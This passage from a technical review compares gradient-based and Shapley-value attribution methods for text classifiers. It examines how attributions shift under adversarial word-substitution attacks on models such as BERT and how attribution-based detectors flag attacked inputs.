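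Lerma and Lucas warn that, for this reason, two training runs could produce classifiers that behave alike but have very different logit gradients. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) makes the same observation and tries to explain why logit gradients often look meaningful when good predictions don't require it. It proposes that a classifier's logits implicitly define a model of what inputs from each class look like, and that the gradients look meaningful when this model resembles the real data. We don't know how large the terms shared by all the logits usually are in text classifiers.

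Lerma and Lucas generally favour probabilities, but they recommend logits for methods that suffer from vanishing gradients. Gradient-norm saliency is such a method. With two classes, the gradient of the lead itself seems to be a better option, because anything added to both logits cancels out and the confidence factor doesn't appear. With more classes, one can use the lead over a chosen rival, such as the class that wins after the attack.

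Bastings and colleagues report that the choice between logits and probabilities made little difference to gradient norms in their tests. But their classifiers compute the probability from a single logit, so switching from the logit to the probability multiplies every token's gradient by the same positive number and could hardly have changed the tokens' ranking. The result may therefore not apply to classifiers with a separate logit for each class.

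Using logits also doesn't remove saturation inside the network. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this with a function that rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. Similarly, a text classifier's score might count words of praise but stop at 1. If a review contains "brilliant" and "superb", the score is 1, and a small change to either word leaves it there, so both gradients are zero. Removing either word alone also has no effect, but removing both lowers the score to 0. Each word's Shapley value is 0.5.

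### Three modifications

**Gradient times input** is the dot product of the gradient and the token's embedding, $g_i \cdot x_i$. According to Ancona and colleagues, it was originally meant to sharpen attribution maps of images. For text, it also combines the slopes into one score per word, and *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models* (2021) uses it for that. It restores the sign and accounts for the embedding, so in the linear example it gives the correct contributions, 3 and −4.

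In a nonlinear network, the scores generally don't add up to the output minus the output at zero. They also depend on the slope at the input, so "brilliant" and "superb" still score zero. The method also implicitly compares each embedding with a vector of zeros, which may not usefully represent the absence of a word.

**Integrated gradients**, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, deals with saturation by following the slope all the way from a baseline to the input. If $b$ is the baseline, the score of token $i$ is

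$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - b_i)\cdot\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S\big(b+\alpha(x-b)\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The integral averages the gradient over points on a straight line from $b$ to $x$. In the praise example, the line starts with no praise and ends with both praise words fully present. The output rises over the first half of the line and is flat over the second, so each word has an average slope of 0.5 and gets a score of 0.5. The scores satisfy completeness, because adding up the slopes along a path gives the total change in output.

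Integrated gradients and Shapley values agree here, but they can differ. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of an output equal to the smaller of two inputs, with baselines of zero and actual values of 1 and 3. Integrated gradients assigns the whole output to the first input, which is the smaller one along the straight line from the baseline to the actual values. Shapley values give each input half, because neither raises the output until the other is present. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

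The analyst chooses the baseline, as with Shapley values. For text, it might be a vector of zeros, the embedding of the mask token or an average embedding. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, course notes on attribution, warns that changing the baseline can alter the scores dramatically. The choice between logits and probabilities also matters more here than for a single gradient. Confidence changes along the line, so probabilities give more weight to the part where no class has a high probability, which can change how the tokens rank. Bastings and colleagues did see different results for logits and probabilities in this case.

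Researchers also use the name for calculations that lack the method's main advantage, which is that its scores add up to the change in output. Chiang and Lee, for example, take the L2 norm of the summed gradients, which removes the sign, so their scores need not add up to that change. Anyone who wants to explain a flipped answer by adding up the scores should check which version a program uses.

**SmoothGrad** addresses a different problem, that gradients can fluctuate sharply between almost identical inputs. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) moved from one image to another that looked the same to a person. The gradients for a single pixel changed a great deal along the way, although the classifier was right throughout. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over many copies of the input, each with random noise added. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues saw little improvement beyond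 50 copies. They judged the averaged maps to be better by looking at them, but a map that looks more sensible to a person isn't necessarily a more accurate account of the classifier.

For text, one adds the noise to the embeddings, and the result depends on whether one averages the gradients or their norms. If half of the noisy copies give a gradient of (3, 4) and the other half give (−3, −4), the average gradient is zero but the average norm is 5. Sarpong and Commey (2026) show in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that averaging the signed gradients gives the exact gradient of a smoothed version of the classifier, but averaging absolute values doesn't give the gradient of any smoothed classifier. Chiang and Lee average the norms, so a token's score stays high when its gradients fluctuate, even if they largely cancel out.

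### From tiny changes to whole words

An attacker who replaces a word swaps its embedding for another that may be far away, rather than moving it by a tiny amount, so the gradient norm is a poor guide to how the score will change. In the linear example, where the gradient is (3, 4), consider three replacements, each at a distance of 5 from the original word. Changing the embedding by (3, 4) raises the score by 25, changing it by (−3, −4) lowers the score by 25, and changing it by (4, −3) leaves the score the same. The original word's saliency is the same in all three cases. A word with a low norm can also be more dangerous to replace than one with a high norm, if its available substitutes are further away or lie in a direction that affects the score more.

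With both texts, one can do better by using the whole gradient to predict the effect of the substitution, $g_i \cdot (x_i' - x_i)$, where $x_i'$ is the new embedding. HotFlip, an attack that Wang and colleagues describe, uses a similar approximation to choose replacement words, so local slopes evidently help somewhat to predict the effects of real edits. But the prediction assumes that the slope stays constant between the old embedding and the new one. It fails completely in the praise example, where the predicted effect of removing both words is zero.

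One measure of such errors is infidelity, which Sarpong and Commey define as the average squared difference between the change in output that a set of attributions predicts and the actual change. The result depends on which input changes are tested. A gradient may predict the effects of tiny random noise very well and those of whole-word substitutions badly, and only the second test is relevant to a word-level attack. Gradient norms can't make these predictions because they don't include the gradient's direction.

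The difference between tiny changes and whole-word substitutions also weakens one argument for using saliency to detect attacks. Shen and colleagues reason that an attack guided by gradients will make the largest changes to the words with the largest gradients, so saliency should point to the altered words. But their derivation treats embeddings as continuous. In practice, an attacker has to find a real word that fits the sentence, and the word with the largest gradient may have no suitable synonym. The derivation is a reason to try saliency, but experiments are needed to measure how well it works.

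Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad have a related weakness because they evaluate the classifier at points between or around real embeddings. Bau Lab notes that these points may not correspond to any word, and describes a variant of integrated gradients that follows a curved path closer to real embeddings. Plain gradient-norm saliency avoids this problem because it runs the classifier only on the actual text. It needs no baseline or masked words, so the strange behaviour of classifiers on half-masked reviews can't affect it.

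### Cost and access

A forward pass runs the classifier on an input, and a backward pass calculates the gradients for all the tokens at once. A backward pass typically takes about twice as long as a forward pass. The table compares the methods on a text of 100 tokens, using common settings.

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes | Signed scores | Scores add up to the change in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
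| Gradient norm | 1 | 1 | No | No |
| Gradient times input | 1 | 1 | Yes | Only if the model is linear |
| SmoothGrad with norms, 50 copies | 50 | 50 | No | No |
| Integrated gradients | 20 to 300 | 20 to 300 | Yes | Yes, nearly |
| Permutation sampling, 25 orders | About 2,500 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| KernelSHAP, 8,000 subsets | 8,000 | 0 | Yes | Yes |

Gradient norms take little enough computation to calculate for every text a classifier receives, while accurate Shapley values usually take too much. Repeating the calculation on the same text also gives the same scores, apart from rounding, so a difference between the scores of a clean text and an attacked one can't come from sampling error, whereas with KernelSHAP it can. Integrated gradients also gives repeatable scores once the baseline and the number of steps are fixed, but SmoothGrad doesn't, because it adds random noise.

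Estimating Shapley values requires less access to the classifier than computing gradients. Permutation sampling and KernelSHAP need only the classifier's outputs, so an outside analyst can apply them to a commercial classifier that returns a score for each text submitted. Backward passes require the network's weights, or at least a service that runs them for the analyst. This usually limits gradient methods to the classifier's owner and people studying openly available models. Wang and colleagues also showed that whoever builds a model can make its gradients misleading, even to an analyst who has the weights.

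## How is the shift between a clean and an attacked input measured?

The attribution shift is the measured difference between a clean text's attributions and those of its attacked version. To calculate it, an analyst matches the tokens of the two texts, chooses a class to explain, runs the same attribution method on both texts, and compares the scores. Poorly matched tokens or a poorly chosen class can produce a large shift even if the classifier treats almost every word as it did before.

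### Matching the tokens

If an attacker replaces one word with another and each is a single token, the clean and attacked texts line up. If the attacker mistypes "inspire" as "inspird", BERT reads three tokens instead of one, and every later word moves two places along. Comparing scores by position then matches each later word with a different word. Chan and colleagues had the same difficulty when they compared a model's internal states on clean and perturbed text. Cutting both texts to the same length made the arrays the same size but didn't align the tokens.

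Comparing whole words is usually safer than comparing tokens. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) computes a word's SHAP score by adding up the scores of all tokens that overlap the word. Adding suits Shapley values because they divide a total among the tokens. For gradient norms, taking the maximum, as Chiang and Lee do, is a better choice.

Inserted and deleted words have no counterpart in the other text. The analyst can give such a word a score of zero in the text that lacks it, which makes sense for Shapley values because an absent word contributes nothing. The analyst can also leave the word out of the comparison, but this hides part of what the attacker did. When the attacker replaces a word such as "great", the analyst also has to decide whether the original and its replacement are one item whose score has changed or two different items.

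### Choosing the explained class

Suppose a review consists of the words "great, fun, slow, film", which contribute 2, 1, −1 and 0 to the positive class. The classifier adds these up and chooses the positive class if the total is above zero. An attacker replaces "great" with a word that contributes −1, and the total falls from 2 to −1. A word's contribution to the negative class is its contribution to the positive class with the sign reversed.

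| Word | Clean text, positive class | Attacked text, positive class | Attacked text, negative class |
|---|---|---|---|
| great, or its replacement | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| fun | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| slow | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| film | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 2 | −1 | 1 |

If we explain the positive class both times, the scores of the other three words don't change. If we explain each text for its own predicted class, their order reverses from "fun, film, slow" to "slow, film, fun", even though the classifier treats these words exactly as before. The order reverses because the predicted class has changed, so "fun" is now evidence against the prediction instead of for it.

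To measure a shift, one should explain the clean and attacked texts for the same class. Explaining each text for the class the classifier gave it instead shows which words support that answer. With more than two classes, a sensible choice is to explain, for both texts, the original class's lead over the class that wins after the attack.

Software doesn't necessarily require the user to explain the same class for the clean and attacked texts. In *ferret* (Attanasio, Pastor and colleagues, 2022), a library for comparing attribution methods, the user sets the target class. In *Interpreto* (2025), naming a target is optional. If a program explains the predicted class by default, it will switch classes without warning when the attack changes the prediction.

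This problem largely doesn't affect gradient norms. With two classes, the probabilities add up to one, so their gradients have the same length and point in opposite directions. Some image saliency methods also give similar results for different classes. In *CASE*, Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) explained the same image for a classifier's top two classes and measured how much the most salient 5% of pixels overlapped. Most of the five widely used methods they tested failed to distinguish the classes. A method that can't distinguish classes won't produce an artificial reversal, but it also can't show why the classifier chose one class over the other.

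### Comparing the scores

**Rank correlation** measures whether the two texts put the words in the same order. Kendall's version counts pairs of words:

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Here $C$ is the number of pairs in the same order in both lists, $D$ is the number in opposite orders, and $n$ is the number of words. The result is 1 for identical orders, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for a complete reversal. Every pair counts equally, so changes among unimportant words can hide a change at the top of the list. If the most important of 20 words drops to last place and the rest keep their order, the correlation is still 0.8.

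The standard formula needs two complete lists of the same items. Yoo, Escobedo and Skolfield (2018), in *A New Correlation Coefficient for Comparing and Aggregating Non-strict and Incomplete Rankings*, extend it to lists with ties and gaps. They count a tie in only one list as half a reversal, drop every item missing from either list, and divide by the number of pairs that remain. They designed the measure to combine rankings from judges who each saw only some of the candidates. It makes sense to ignore a candidate a judge never saw, but in an attacked text the missing word is the one the attacker removed. If we match our example by token, the measure drops both "great" and its replacement. The correlation for the positive class is then 1, even though the edit flipped the answer. The related distance is also zero whenever the lists share fewer than two items, even though such texts have almost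 nothing in common.

**Top-k overlap** compares only the highest-scoring words. *Let's Agree to Disagree* (2024), a comparison of attribution methods for text summarisation, ranks features by the size of their scores and divides the number that appear in both top-k lists by $k$. It starts at $k=2$ and allows larger values for longer articles. The choice of $k$ matters because two random top-k lists from a text of $n$ words share a fraction $k/n$ of their entries on average. With $k=5$, that is 50% for a ten-word text and 5% for a hundred-word text.

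This overlap ignores signs, the order within the list and everything below the cut-off. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) defines stricter versions that also require the same rank, the same sign or both. Requiring the same sign would catch a misreading like the change from "worst" to "tough". Overlap also depends on the number of tokens. If a misspelled word breaks into three high-scoring pieces, they can take three of the top five places and push out words whose scores haven't changed.

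**The share of attribution on edited tokens** is the sum of their scores, ignoring signs, divided by the same sum for the whole text:

$$\text{share} = \frac{\sum_{i \in E} |\phi_i|}{\sum_{i} |\phi_i|}$$

where $E$ is the set of edited tokens. It doesn't show what happens among the unedited words. Splitting a word can also inflate it, for example because pieces with opposite signs don't cancel, so one should combine the scores within each word first.

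The table applies these measures to the four-word review.

| Measure | Both texts explained for the positive class | Each text explained for its own class |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation, three unedited words | 1 | −1 |
| Rank correlation, all four positions | 0.17 | −0.17 |
| Top-3 overlap, matching by position | 100% | 100% |
| Top-3 overlap, matching by token | 67% | 67% |
| Share on the edited word, before and after | 50%, then 33% | 50%, then 33% |

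The edited word's share falls, even though changing that word alone flipped the answer. For scores that satisfy completeness, the change in each word's score is more informative. Here the total drops by 3, all of it at the edited position. In a real network, other words' scores usually change too, but this needn't mean that the classifier now relies more on them. If "not good" becomes "very good" and "very" has no effect, the Shapley value of "good" rises from 0.5 to 2 because "not" no longer interferes with it.

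### Manna and Sett's test

Manna and Sett turned their argument that attributions should change when an attack changes the answer into a test of attribution methods. They call the average distance between the two sets of scores "adversarial sensitivity" and calculate it from the correlation of Yoo and colleagues:

$$d = 1 - \frac{\tau + 1}{2}$$

Identical rankings have a distance of 0, unrelated ones about 0.5 and reversed ones 1. Manna and Sett chose this correlation because attacks often change the number of tokens. They considered rank-biased overlap, which gives more weight to the top of the list, but rejected it because the analyst has to choose how quickly the weight declines.

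They tested six methods, including LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the text. The classifiers were BERT and a smaller version called DistilBERT. The datasets were SST-2 (positive and negative sentences from film reviews), AG News (news stories on four topics) and a set of hateful and non-hateful tweets. One attack substituted similar words, another altered characters, and a third changed details such as names, places and numbers. Each cell of the table gives the distances for these attacks in that order.

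| Classifier and method | SST-2 | AG News | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, LIME | 0.74, 0.75, 0.86 | 0.64, 0.54, 0.68 | 0.76, 0.75, 0.82 |
| BERT, SHAP | 0.71, 0.70, 0.84 | 0.62, 0.52, 0.67 | 0.80, 0.79, 0.86 |
| BERT, gradient | 0.17, 0.18, 0.04 | 0.23, 0.34, 0.14 | 0.16, 0.17, 0.07 |
| BERT, integrated gradients | 0.53, 0.55, 0.52 | 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.51, 0.52, 0.51 |
| BERT, gradient × input | 0.66, 0.67, 0.86 | 0.62, 0.54, 0.67 | 0.73, 0.71, 0.71 |
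| BERT, integrated gradients × input | 0.76, 0.76, 0.85 | 0.56, 0.52, 0.56 | 0.75, 0.75, 0.74 |
| DistilBERT, LIME | 0.77, 0.72, 0.81 | 0.66, 0.64, 0.72 | 0.77, 0.75, 0.83 |
| DistilBERT, SHAP | 0.76, 0.74, 0.80 | 0.64, 0.61, 0.70 | 0.76, 0.73, 0.84 |
| DistilBERT, gradient | 0.18, 0.20, 0.07 | 0.21, 0.23, 0.13 | 0.18, 0.20, 0.09 |
| DistilBERT, integrated gradients | 0.56, 0.55, 0.55 | 0.52, 0.53, 0.54 | 0.56, 0.55, 0.58 |
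| DistilBERT, gradient × input | 0.71, 0.63, 0.83 | 0.59, 0.57, 0.69 | 0.71, 0.67, 0.82 |
| DistilBERT, integrated gradients × input | 0.76, 0.70, 0.80 | 0.58, 0.57, 0.54 | 0.76, 0.72, 0.84 |

Some of these averages probably rest on few texts. BERT was still 99.42% accurate on SST-2 after the attack on names and numbers, so that attack rarely succeeded. The tweet classifiers were also poor before any attack, with accuracies of 54% for BERT and 52% for DistilBERT on a two-class task.

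Manna and Sett conclude that gradients, and to a lesser extent integrated gradients, aren't sensitive enough to attacks. Gradient × input is far more sensitive than the gradient by their measure, but the gradient did better in their removal tests. Removing the tokens that the gradient scored highest lowered BERT's confidence on SST-2 by 0.36 on average, compared with 0.22 for gradient × input.

They describe their test as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness, and it is easy to pass. A method that assigned random scores would get about 0.5 and beat the gradient in every column. A larger distance also isn't necessarily better. In the four-word review, the correct scores for the positive class give a distance of 0.42 over all four positions, which is less than random scores would give.

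Converting the distances back into correlations, using $\tau = 1 - 2d$, makes them easier to interpret. For BERT on SST-2 under word substitution, SHAP's distance of 0.71 becomes a correlation of −0.42, and the gradient's distance of 0.17 becomes 0.66. SHAP's negative correlation means that the order of its scores tended to reverse under attack. Random scrambling would have given a correlation of about zero.

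Sign reversal may explain much of this gap. This is an inference from the published figures, which Manna and Sett neither propose nor test. They define a token's score as its importance for the prediction on that text. Taken literally, this means explaining each text for the class predicted for it. They ran the methods with ferret but don't state which target class they set. In Attanasio and colleagues' worked example, SHAP and gradient × input produce both positive and negative scores, while the plain gradient scores are all positive, as norms would be.

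If the classifier has two classes and the Shapley values explain a probability, explaining the attacked text for the original class instead of the new one would reverse the sign of every value. SHAP's correlation would then be 0.42 and its distance 0.29. The gap between SHAP's distance and the gradient's would shrink from 0.54 to 0.12.

The results for edits to names and numbers fit this account. These edits probably change the least text, and in all six combinations of classifier and dataset they produce a smaller gradient distance than word substitution does, but a larger SHAP distance. We would expect this if the signs reverse, because the fewer words an attacker changes, the closer the SHAP values come to a perfect reversal. SHAP distances are also lower on AG News, where evidence against one of four topics isn't automatically evidence for the new answer.

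Plain integrated gradients fits this explanation less well. Its scores also have signs in the worked example, but its distance stays near 0.5 for every attack. If Manna and Sett used the same target class for both texts, the negative correlations need another explanation. Repeating the test with a fixed class would show whether a change of target class caused them.

### Shifts that any edit would cause

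Even with a fixed class and well-matched tokens, a large shift may have little to do with the attack's success, because attacks often choose words that already have high scores. Manna and Sett's word attack starts with the words whose removal affects the output most, and the effect of removal is itself an attribution score. Replacing the highest-scoring word with almost anything will usually lower the score at that position.

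This selection may also affect some methods more than others. Manna and Sett avoided gradient-guided attacks because these could bias the comparison with gradient-based explanations, and they consider removal-guided attacks fair to nearly all modern methods. But in their results for BERT on SST-2, LIME and SHAP have the highest correlations with removal scores (0.33 and 0.26, compared with 0.10 for the gradient), so the attack is more likely to hit words that LIME and SHAP rank highly. This can't explain all the differences between methods, since integrated gradients × input has a correlation of only 0.02 with removal scores and a distance of 0.76.

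Harmless edits can also change attributions. In *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition*, Sakib, Wang and colleagues (2026) replaced words with synonyms at a rate of 20%, calculated SHAP values and measured their cosine similarity, which compares two lists of scores entry by entry. For BERT on SST-2, the average similarity fell from 0.1097 to 0.0945, a statistically significant drop of about 14%.

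But this is weak evidence about any particular text, because Sakib and colleagues compared different texts with the same label, not each original with its own paraphrase. Similarity was very low even before the edits. They also used only 100 model evaluations per text, which makes KernelSHAP very noisy. They acknowledge that their measure includes noise from the attribution method.

Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026) make a more direct comparison in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, although they scored blocks of text rather than tokens. They duplicated, paraphrased and reordered parts of the input to GPT-2, an early text-generating model, and kept only cases where its output stayed the same. When they computed scores by removing parts of the input, the scores from before and after the edits had an average rank correlation of 0.81, so scores can shift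 modestly even when the output doesn't change.

### Matched edits as a control

Making other edits at the same positions can separate the attack's effect from the effect of editing itself. Chan and colleagues did this for attacks on text-generating models, although they measured outputs and internal states rather than attributions. For every token the attack replaced, they made a control text with a random token in the same place. The table shows GPT-2's negative log-likelihood on the text, where higher values mean worse predictions.

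| Maximum share of tokens edited | Clean text | Random replacements | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.92 | 4.81 | 5.38 |
| 30% | 3.92 | 8.52 | 11.03 |

The attack did more damage than random replacements at both rates in all six models tested. But random replacements at the same positions account for about 61% of the increase at the lower rate and 65% at the higher rate. Without this control, a reader might attribute the whole increase to the attacker's choice of tokens.

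For each attacked text, the analyst makes perhaps 19 control texts by putting other words in the positions the attack edited, then measures how far the attributions for the attacked text and each control are from those for the clean text. The explained class, the attribution method and its settings must be the same throughout. If the attack were no different from the controls, it would have a one in 20 chance of causing a larger shift than all 19 of them.

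Substituting random words shows what any disruption at those positions would do, but it can produce nonsense and may itself flip the answer. Paraphrases that keep the answer show how much scores vary under ordinary rewording. Both are worth using, with the number of tokens matched as well as the number of words. With a sampled method such as KernelSHAP, the analyst should also score the clean text twice, because any shift between those two runs is sampling noise. Manna and Sett's test includes no matched edits, so their distances don't show how much of each shift is specific to a successful attack.

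### Changed reasoning or an unstable method?

Researchers disagree about what it means when attributions change but the answer doesn't. Sengupta and colleagues treat any such change as instability in the explanation. They are concerned with practical questions, such as which retrieved document a language model used, and an explanation is of little use for these if rewording a sentence rearranges it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* gives a mathematical reason to expect this instability in gradients. As Sarpong and Commey explain, many networks consist of units called ReLUs, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. If a unit's input moves from −0.001 to 0.001, its output rises by only 0.001, but its slope jumps from 0 to 1. People can exploit these jumps to change an explanation. BERT uses smoother units, so its slopes change quickly rather than jumping.

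Ju and colleagues argue that the change may be in the model. They point out that giving the same answer is a weak test of similar reasoning, because a two-class model that reasoned at random would still give the same answer half the time. In an experiment with a two-stage classifier, they used an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, to measure the overlap between the words it selected before and after edits that kept the answer the same. For film reviews, the score was 0.32 after editing 10% of the words and 0.18 after editing 20%. Two random selections of a fifth of the words would score about 0.2, so the overlap after editing 20% was no greater than expected by chance.

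The results were similar on a task where the classifier judges whether one sentence follows from another. The classifier selected 40% of the words, so random selection would score about 0.4. The scores on two test sets were 0.43 and 0.52 after 10% edits, and 0.37 and 0.43 after 20% edits.

Sengupta and colleagues' own results are also a reason not to treat every such change as instability. The method they propose, which gives credit only for information that the rest of the input doesn't contain, had a rank correlation of 0.31, the lowest of the three they compared. They defend this as intentional, since their method moves credit away from repeated material. But that defence implies that attributions can change for a good reason while the output stays the same.

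Part of the disagreement is about what the scores should measure. A gradient norm has no sampling error, so when it jumps, the classifier's slope has changed. Exact Shapley values also reflect real changes in the classifier's outputs, though perhaps only on partial texts. Whether such changes mean that the classifier relies on different things depends on what happens when whole words are altered or removed. In the ReLU example, the slope goes from 0 to 1, yet replacing the word with a very different one could have almost the same effect before and after.

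Manna and Sett avoid the problem of unchanged answers by using only successful attacks, but the four-word review shows that most scores can correctly stay the same even when the answer flips. For tests in which the answer stays the same, Ju and colleagues suggest using classifiers trained to resist attacks and excluding low-confidence predictions, since both should make the model's reasoning more stable. On average, these precautions make it more likely that a change in scores comes from instability in the method, but they can't identify the cause for a particular pair of texts. Finding that cause requires changing or restoring individual words and running the classifier again.

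## Can attributions reveal an attack when the clean input is missing?

The owner of a working classifier usually receives only the edited text. With no original to compare it with, the owner can't measure an attribution shift. But if attacked texts tend to have unusual attributions, a second classifier, called a detector, could learn to recognise them. Building one takes four steps:

1. Collect clean texts and use an attack program to make a version of each that flips the classifier's answer.
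2. Compute attributions for the clean and the attacked texts.
3. Train the detector to tell the two groups of attributions apart.
4. For each new text, run the classifier, compute attributions for its answer and pass them to the detector.

The detector needs pairs of clean and attacked texts only during training. After that, it compares each new text with what it has learned about texts in general.

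### From images to text

In *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning*, Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai (2019) built a detector of this kind for images. They computed SHAP values for the neurons in the last layer before the output instead of for pixels, because those neurons represent high-level features of the image. They called the list of values for one input its signature. One classifier sorted small photographs into ten classes and had 64 such neurons, so each signature contained 640 values, one for each neuron and class.

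In one example, an attack made this classifier label a car as a cat. The signature partly resembled an ordinary car's and partly an ordinary cat's. Fidel and colleagues speculated that the attack had altered fragile features, which predict the class well but change easily, and had left sturdier ones alone.

They measured the detector's performance by its AUC, the probability that it gives a random attacked example a higher score than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The AUC was 0.966 for the photographs and 0.967 for handwritten digits. When they left one type of attack out of training and tested the detector on it, the AUCs were about the same (0.965 and 0.973). But they counted the same algorithm as a new type of attack if it measured the size of its edits differently, so the detector had sometimes trained on a close variant of the attack it was tested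 on.

It isn't clear that SHAP was necessary. In the photograph classifier, a single layer of weights connects the 64 neurons to the logits. If the signature explains logits, the exact Shapley value of neuron $j$ for class $c$ is

$$\phi_{jc} = w_{jc}\,(h_j - \bar h_j)$$

where $h_j$ is the neuron's activation, $\bar h_j$ is its average over the baseline images and $w_{jc}$ is a fixed weight. The 640 numbers then contain no information beyond the 64 activations. Fidel and colleagues didn't report results for a detector that reads the activations directly.

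Saito and Wang (2019) scored pixels in *Explaining Away Attacks Against Neural Networks*. Simple detectors used these scores to identify attacked images with about 99% accuracy or more, although all the attacks were variants of one algorithm. The scores were typically smaller for attacked images, which Saito and Wang took to mean that the network had too little evidence for its wrong answers. But in their example, the network was 99% confident both before and after the attack. If the scores explained probabilities and satisfied completeness, their totals would be nearly the same for both images. The smaller scores would then mean that less evidence for and against the answer cancelled out, not that there was less evidence overall.

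### Huber and colleagues' text detector

Huber, Kühn and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to text in *Detecting Word-Level Adversarial Text Attacks via SHapley Additive exPlanations*. Because the attacks changed words, the researchers used the DeepSHAP approximation to score the words of the input. The classifier was a BiLSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text in both directions. They cut or padded each text to 100 tokens and computed one score per position and class, so a signature for two classes contained 200 numbers.

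All the attacked texts came from one program, PWWS, which replaces influential words with synonyms until the class changes. Half of the signatures came from clean texts and half from attacked ones. Huber and colleagues trained three kinds of detector on 80% of the signatures and tested them on the rest. The table gives their F1 scores, which combine the share of attacks a detector catches (recall) with the share of its alarms that are real (precision). The last column is for an earlier detector that relies on attacks inserting rare words.

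| Dataset | Signatures | Neural network | Random forest | Support vector machine | Word-frequency detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 100,000 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.90 | – |
| IMDb film reviews | 3,580 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| SST-2 sentences | 3,162 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Yelp reviews | 940 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.89 | – |

The comparison with the word-frequency detector is only approximate, because Huber and colleagues took its scores from the original publication, and those scores depend heavily on the classifier under attack. When Mosca and colleagues ran the detector on IMDb, it scored 0.80 with an LSTM, which is similar to the BiLSTM, and 0.90 with BERT.

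These detectors may also have learned to recognize low confidence rather than a change in what the classifier relies on. Because PWWS stops once the class changes, the classifier probably has little confidence in many of its answers on attacked texts. If the attribution scores satisfy completeness, a detector can recover that confidence by adding them up. Huber and colleagues didn't report results for a detector that uses only the classifier's confidence, which would have made the test of the attributions fairer.

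Ordinary mistakes cause a similar problem. The BiLSTM classified about 90% of clean texts correctly but, by design, misclassified the attacked ones, so a detector that recognised errors of any kind would do well on this test. Such a detector could still be useful, but its alarms wouldn't be evidence that somebody had edited the text.

### What the cluster suggests

Huber and colleagues plotted the AG News signatures with UMAP, which draws high-dimensional data in two dimensions. The clean texts formed four clusters, one for each topic. Most attacked texts fell into one separate cluster, whatever their original topic. So when an attack makes the classifier label a business story as sport, the story's signature apparently doesn't resemble an ordinary sports story's. This separation helps explain why fairly simple detectors worked.

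The cluster doesn't show what the attacked texts have in common. It could be a few replaced words with too much influence, low confidence, or some pattern specific to PWWS, the program that produced them all. Fidel and colleagues also found one cluster of attacked images, with several types of attack spread across it, so a pattern specific to one program is a less likely explanation for the images. UMAP can distort distances, so the gap between clusters in the plot is a poor measure of how different the signatures are.

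Much of what the detectors learned applied only to the dataset they were trained on. A detector trained on Yelp reviews had an F1 score of 0.71 on IMDb and 0.66 on SST-2. One trained on IMDb scored 0.56 on SST-2, and one trained on SST-2 scored 0.42 on IMDb. On balanced data, random guessing would score about 0.5, and flagging every text as an attack would score 0.67 if F1 treats attacks as the positive class. Only the Yelp detector's score on IMDb is higher than 0.67. Huber and colleagues called the results promising because the Yelp detector came close to the word-frequency detector's scores.

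The format of the signature may be part of the cause. It lists scores by position, and most SST-2 sentences are far shorter than 100 tokens, so a detector trained on them receives mostly padding in the later positions during training.

### Changes in the logits

The word-by-word test of Mosca and colleagues provides a format that doesn't depend on position. For each word $x_i$, it records how far the originally predicted class $y^*$ still leads without that word:

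$$\text{WDR}(x_i) = f(x \setminus x_i)_{y^*} - \max_{y \neq y^*} f(x \setminus x_i)_y$$

Here $f(x \setminus x_i)_y$ is the logit of class $y$ without the word $x_i$. A negative value means that removing the word flips the answer. In the "tough trash" review, "tough" and "silly" both have negative values, but "worst" in the original doesn't. The detector receives these values as a sorted list, which doesn't show which word produced each value, and it can handle any number of classes.

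They trained the detector on PWWS attacks against DistilBERT using IMDb reviews, and its F1 score in that setting was 0.92. Without retraining, it scored 0.93 on AG News and 0.92 when the classifier was BERT, but only 0.84 when the classifier was an older design, either an LSTM or a convolutional network. On IMDb reviews attacked by three other programs, it scored between 0.88 and 0.94. It beat the word-frequency detector in 22 of 28 combinations of classifier, dataset and attack.

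The detector did much worse on short film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, with an F1 score of 0.74 against PWWS. It still caught 85% of the attacks, so its F1 score implies that it flagged more than a third of the clean reviews. Mosca and colleagues point out that a short text, like an attacked one, may contain only a few words that matter. If a clean review is just "a dreadful film", removing "dreadful" should flip the classifier's answer. This limits any detector that looks for a few decisive words.

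The researchers calculated SHAP values for the detector itself to check what it had learned. The first three entries in the sorted list had the most influence, and negative values pointed to an attack. This fits their explanation that most attacks succeed by replacing two or three words.

### Saliency in TextShield

TextShield (Shen et al., 2023) uses gradients instead of word removal. It calculates four scores for each token: the plain gradient; integrated gradients; guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it moves back through the network; and layerwise relevance propagation, which redistributes the output score backwards from layer to layer. TextShield ignores the signs of the scores, passes each of the four lists to its own small recurrent network and combines the results.

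Shen and colleagues tested TextShield with BERT on three datasets and four word-replacement attacks, each time leaving the tested attack out of training. F1 scores ranged from 0.90 to 0.975. They report that TextShield beat the better of the two earlier detectors in 11 of 12 cases, but its advantage over the logit method depends on whose figures you use. For PWWS attacks on BERT, they report 0.892 on IMDb and 0.901 on AG News for the logit method, and 0.927 and 0.922 for TextShield. Mosca and colleagues had reported 0.924 and 0.925 for the logit method, which leaves almost no difference. However, TextShield reached its scores without training on PWWS attacks, whereas the logit detector was trained on them.

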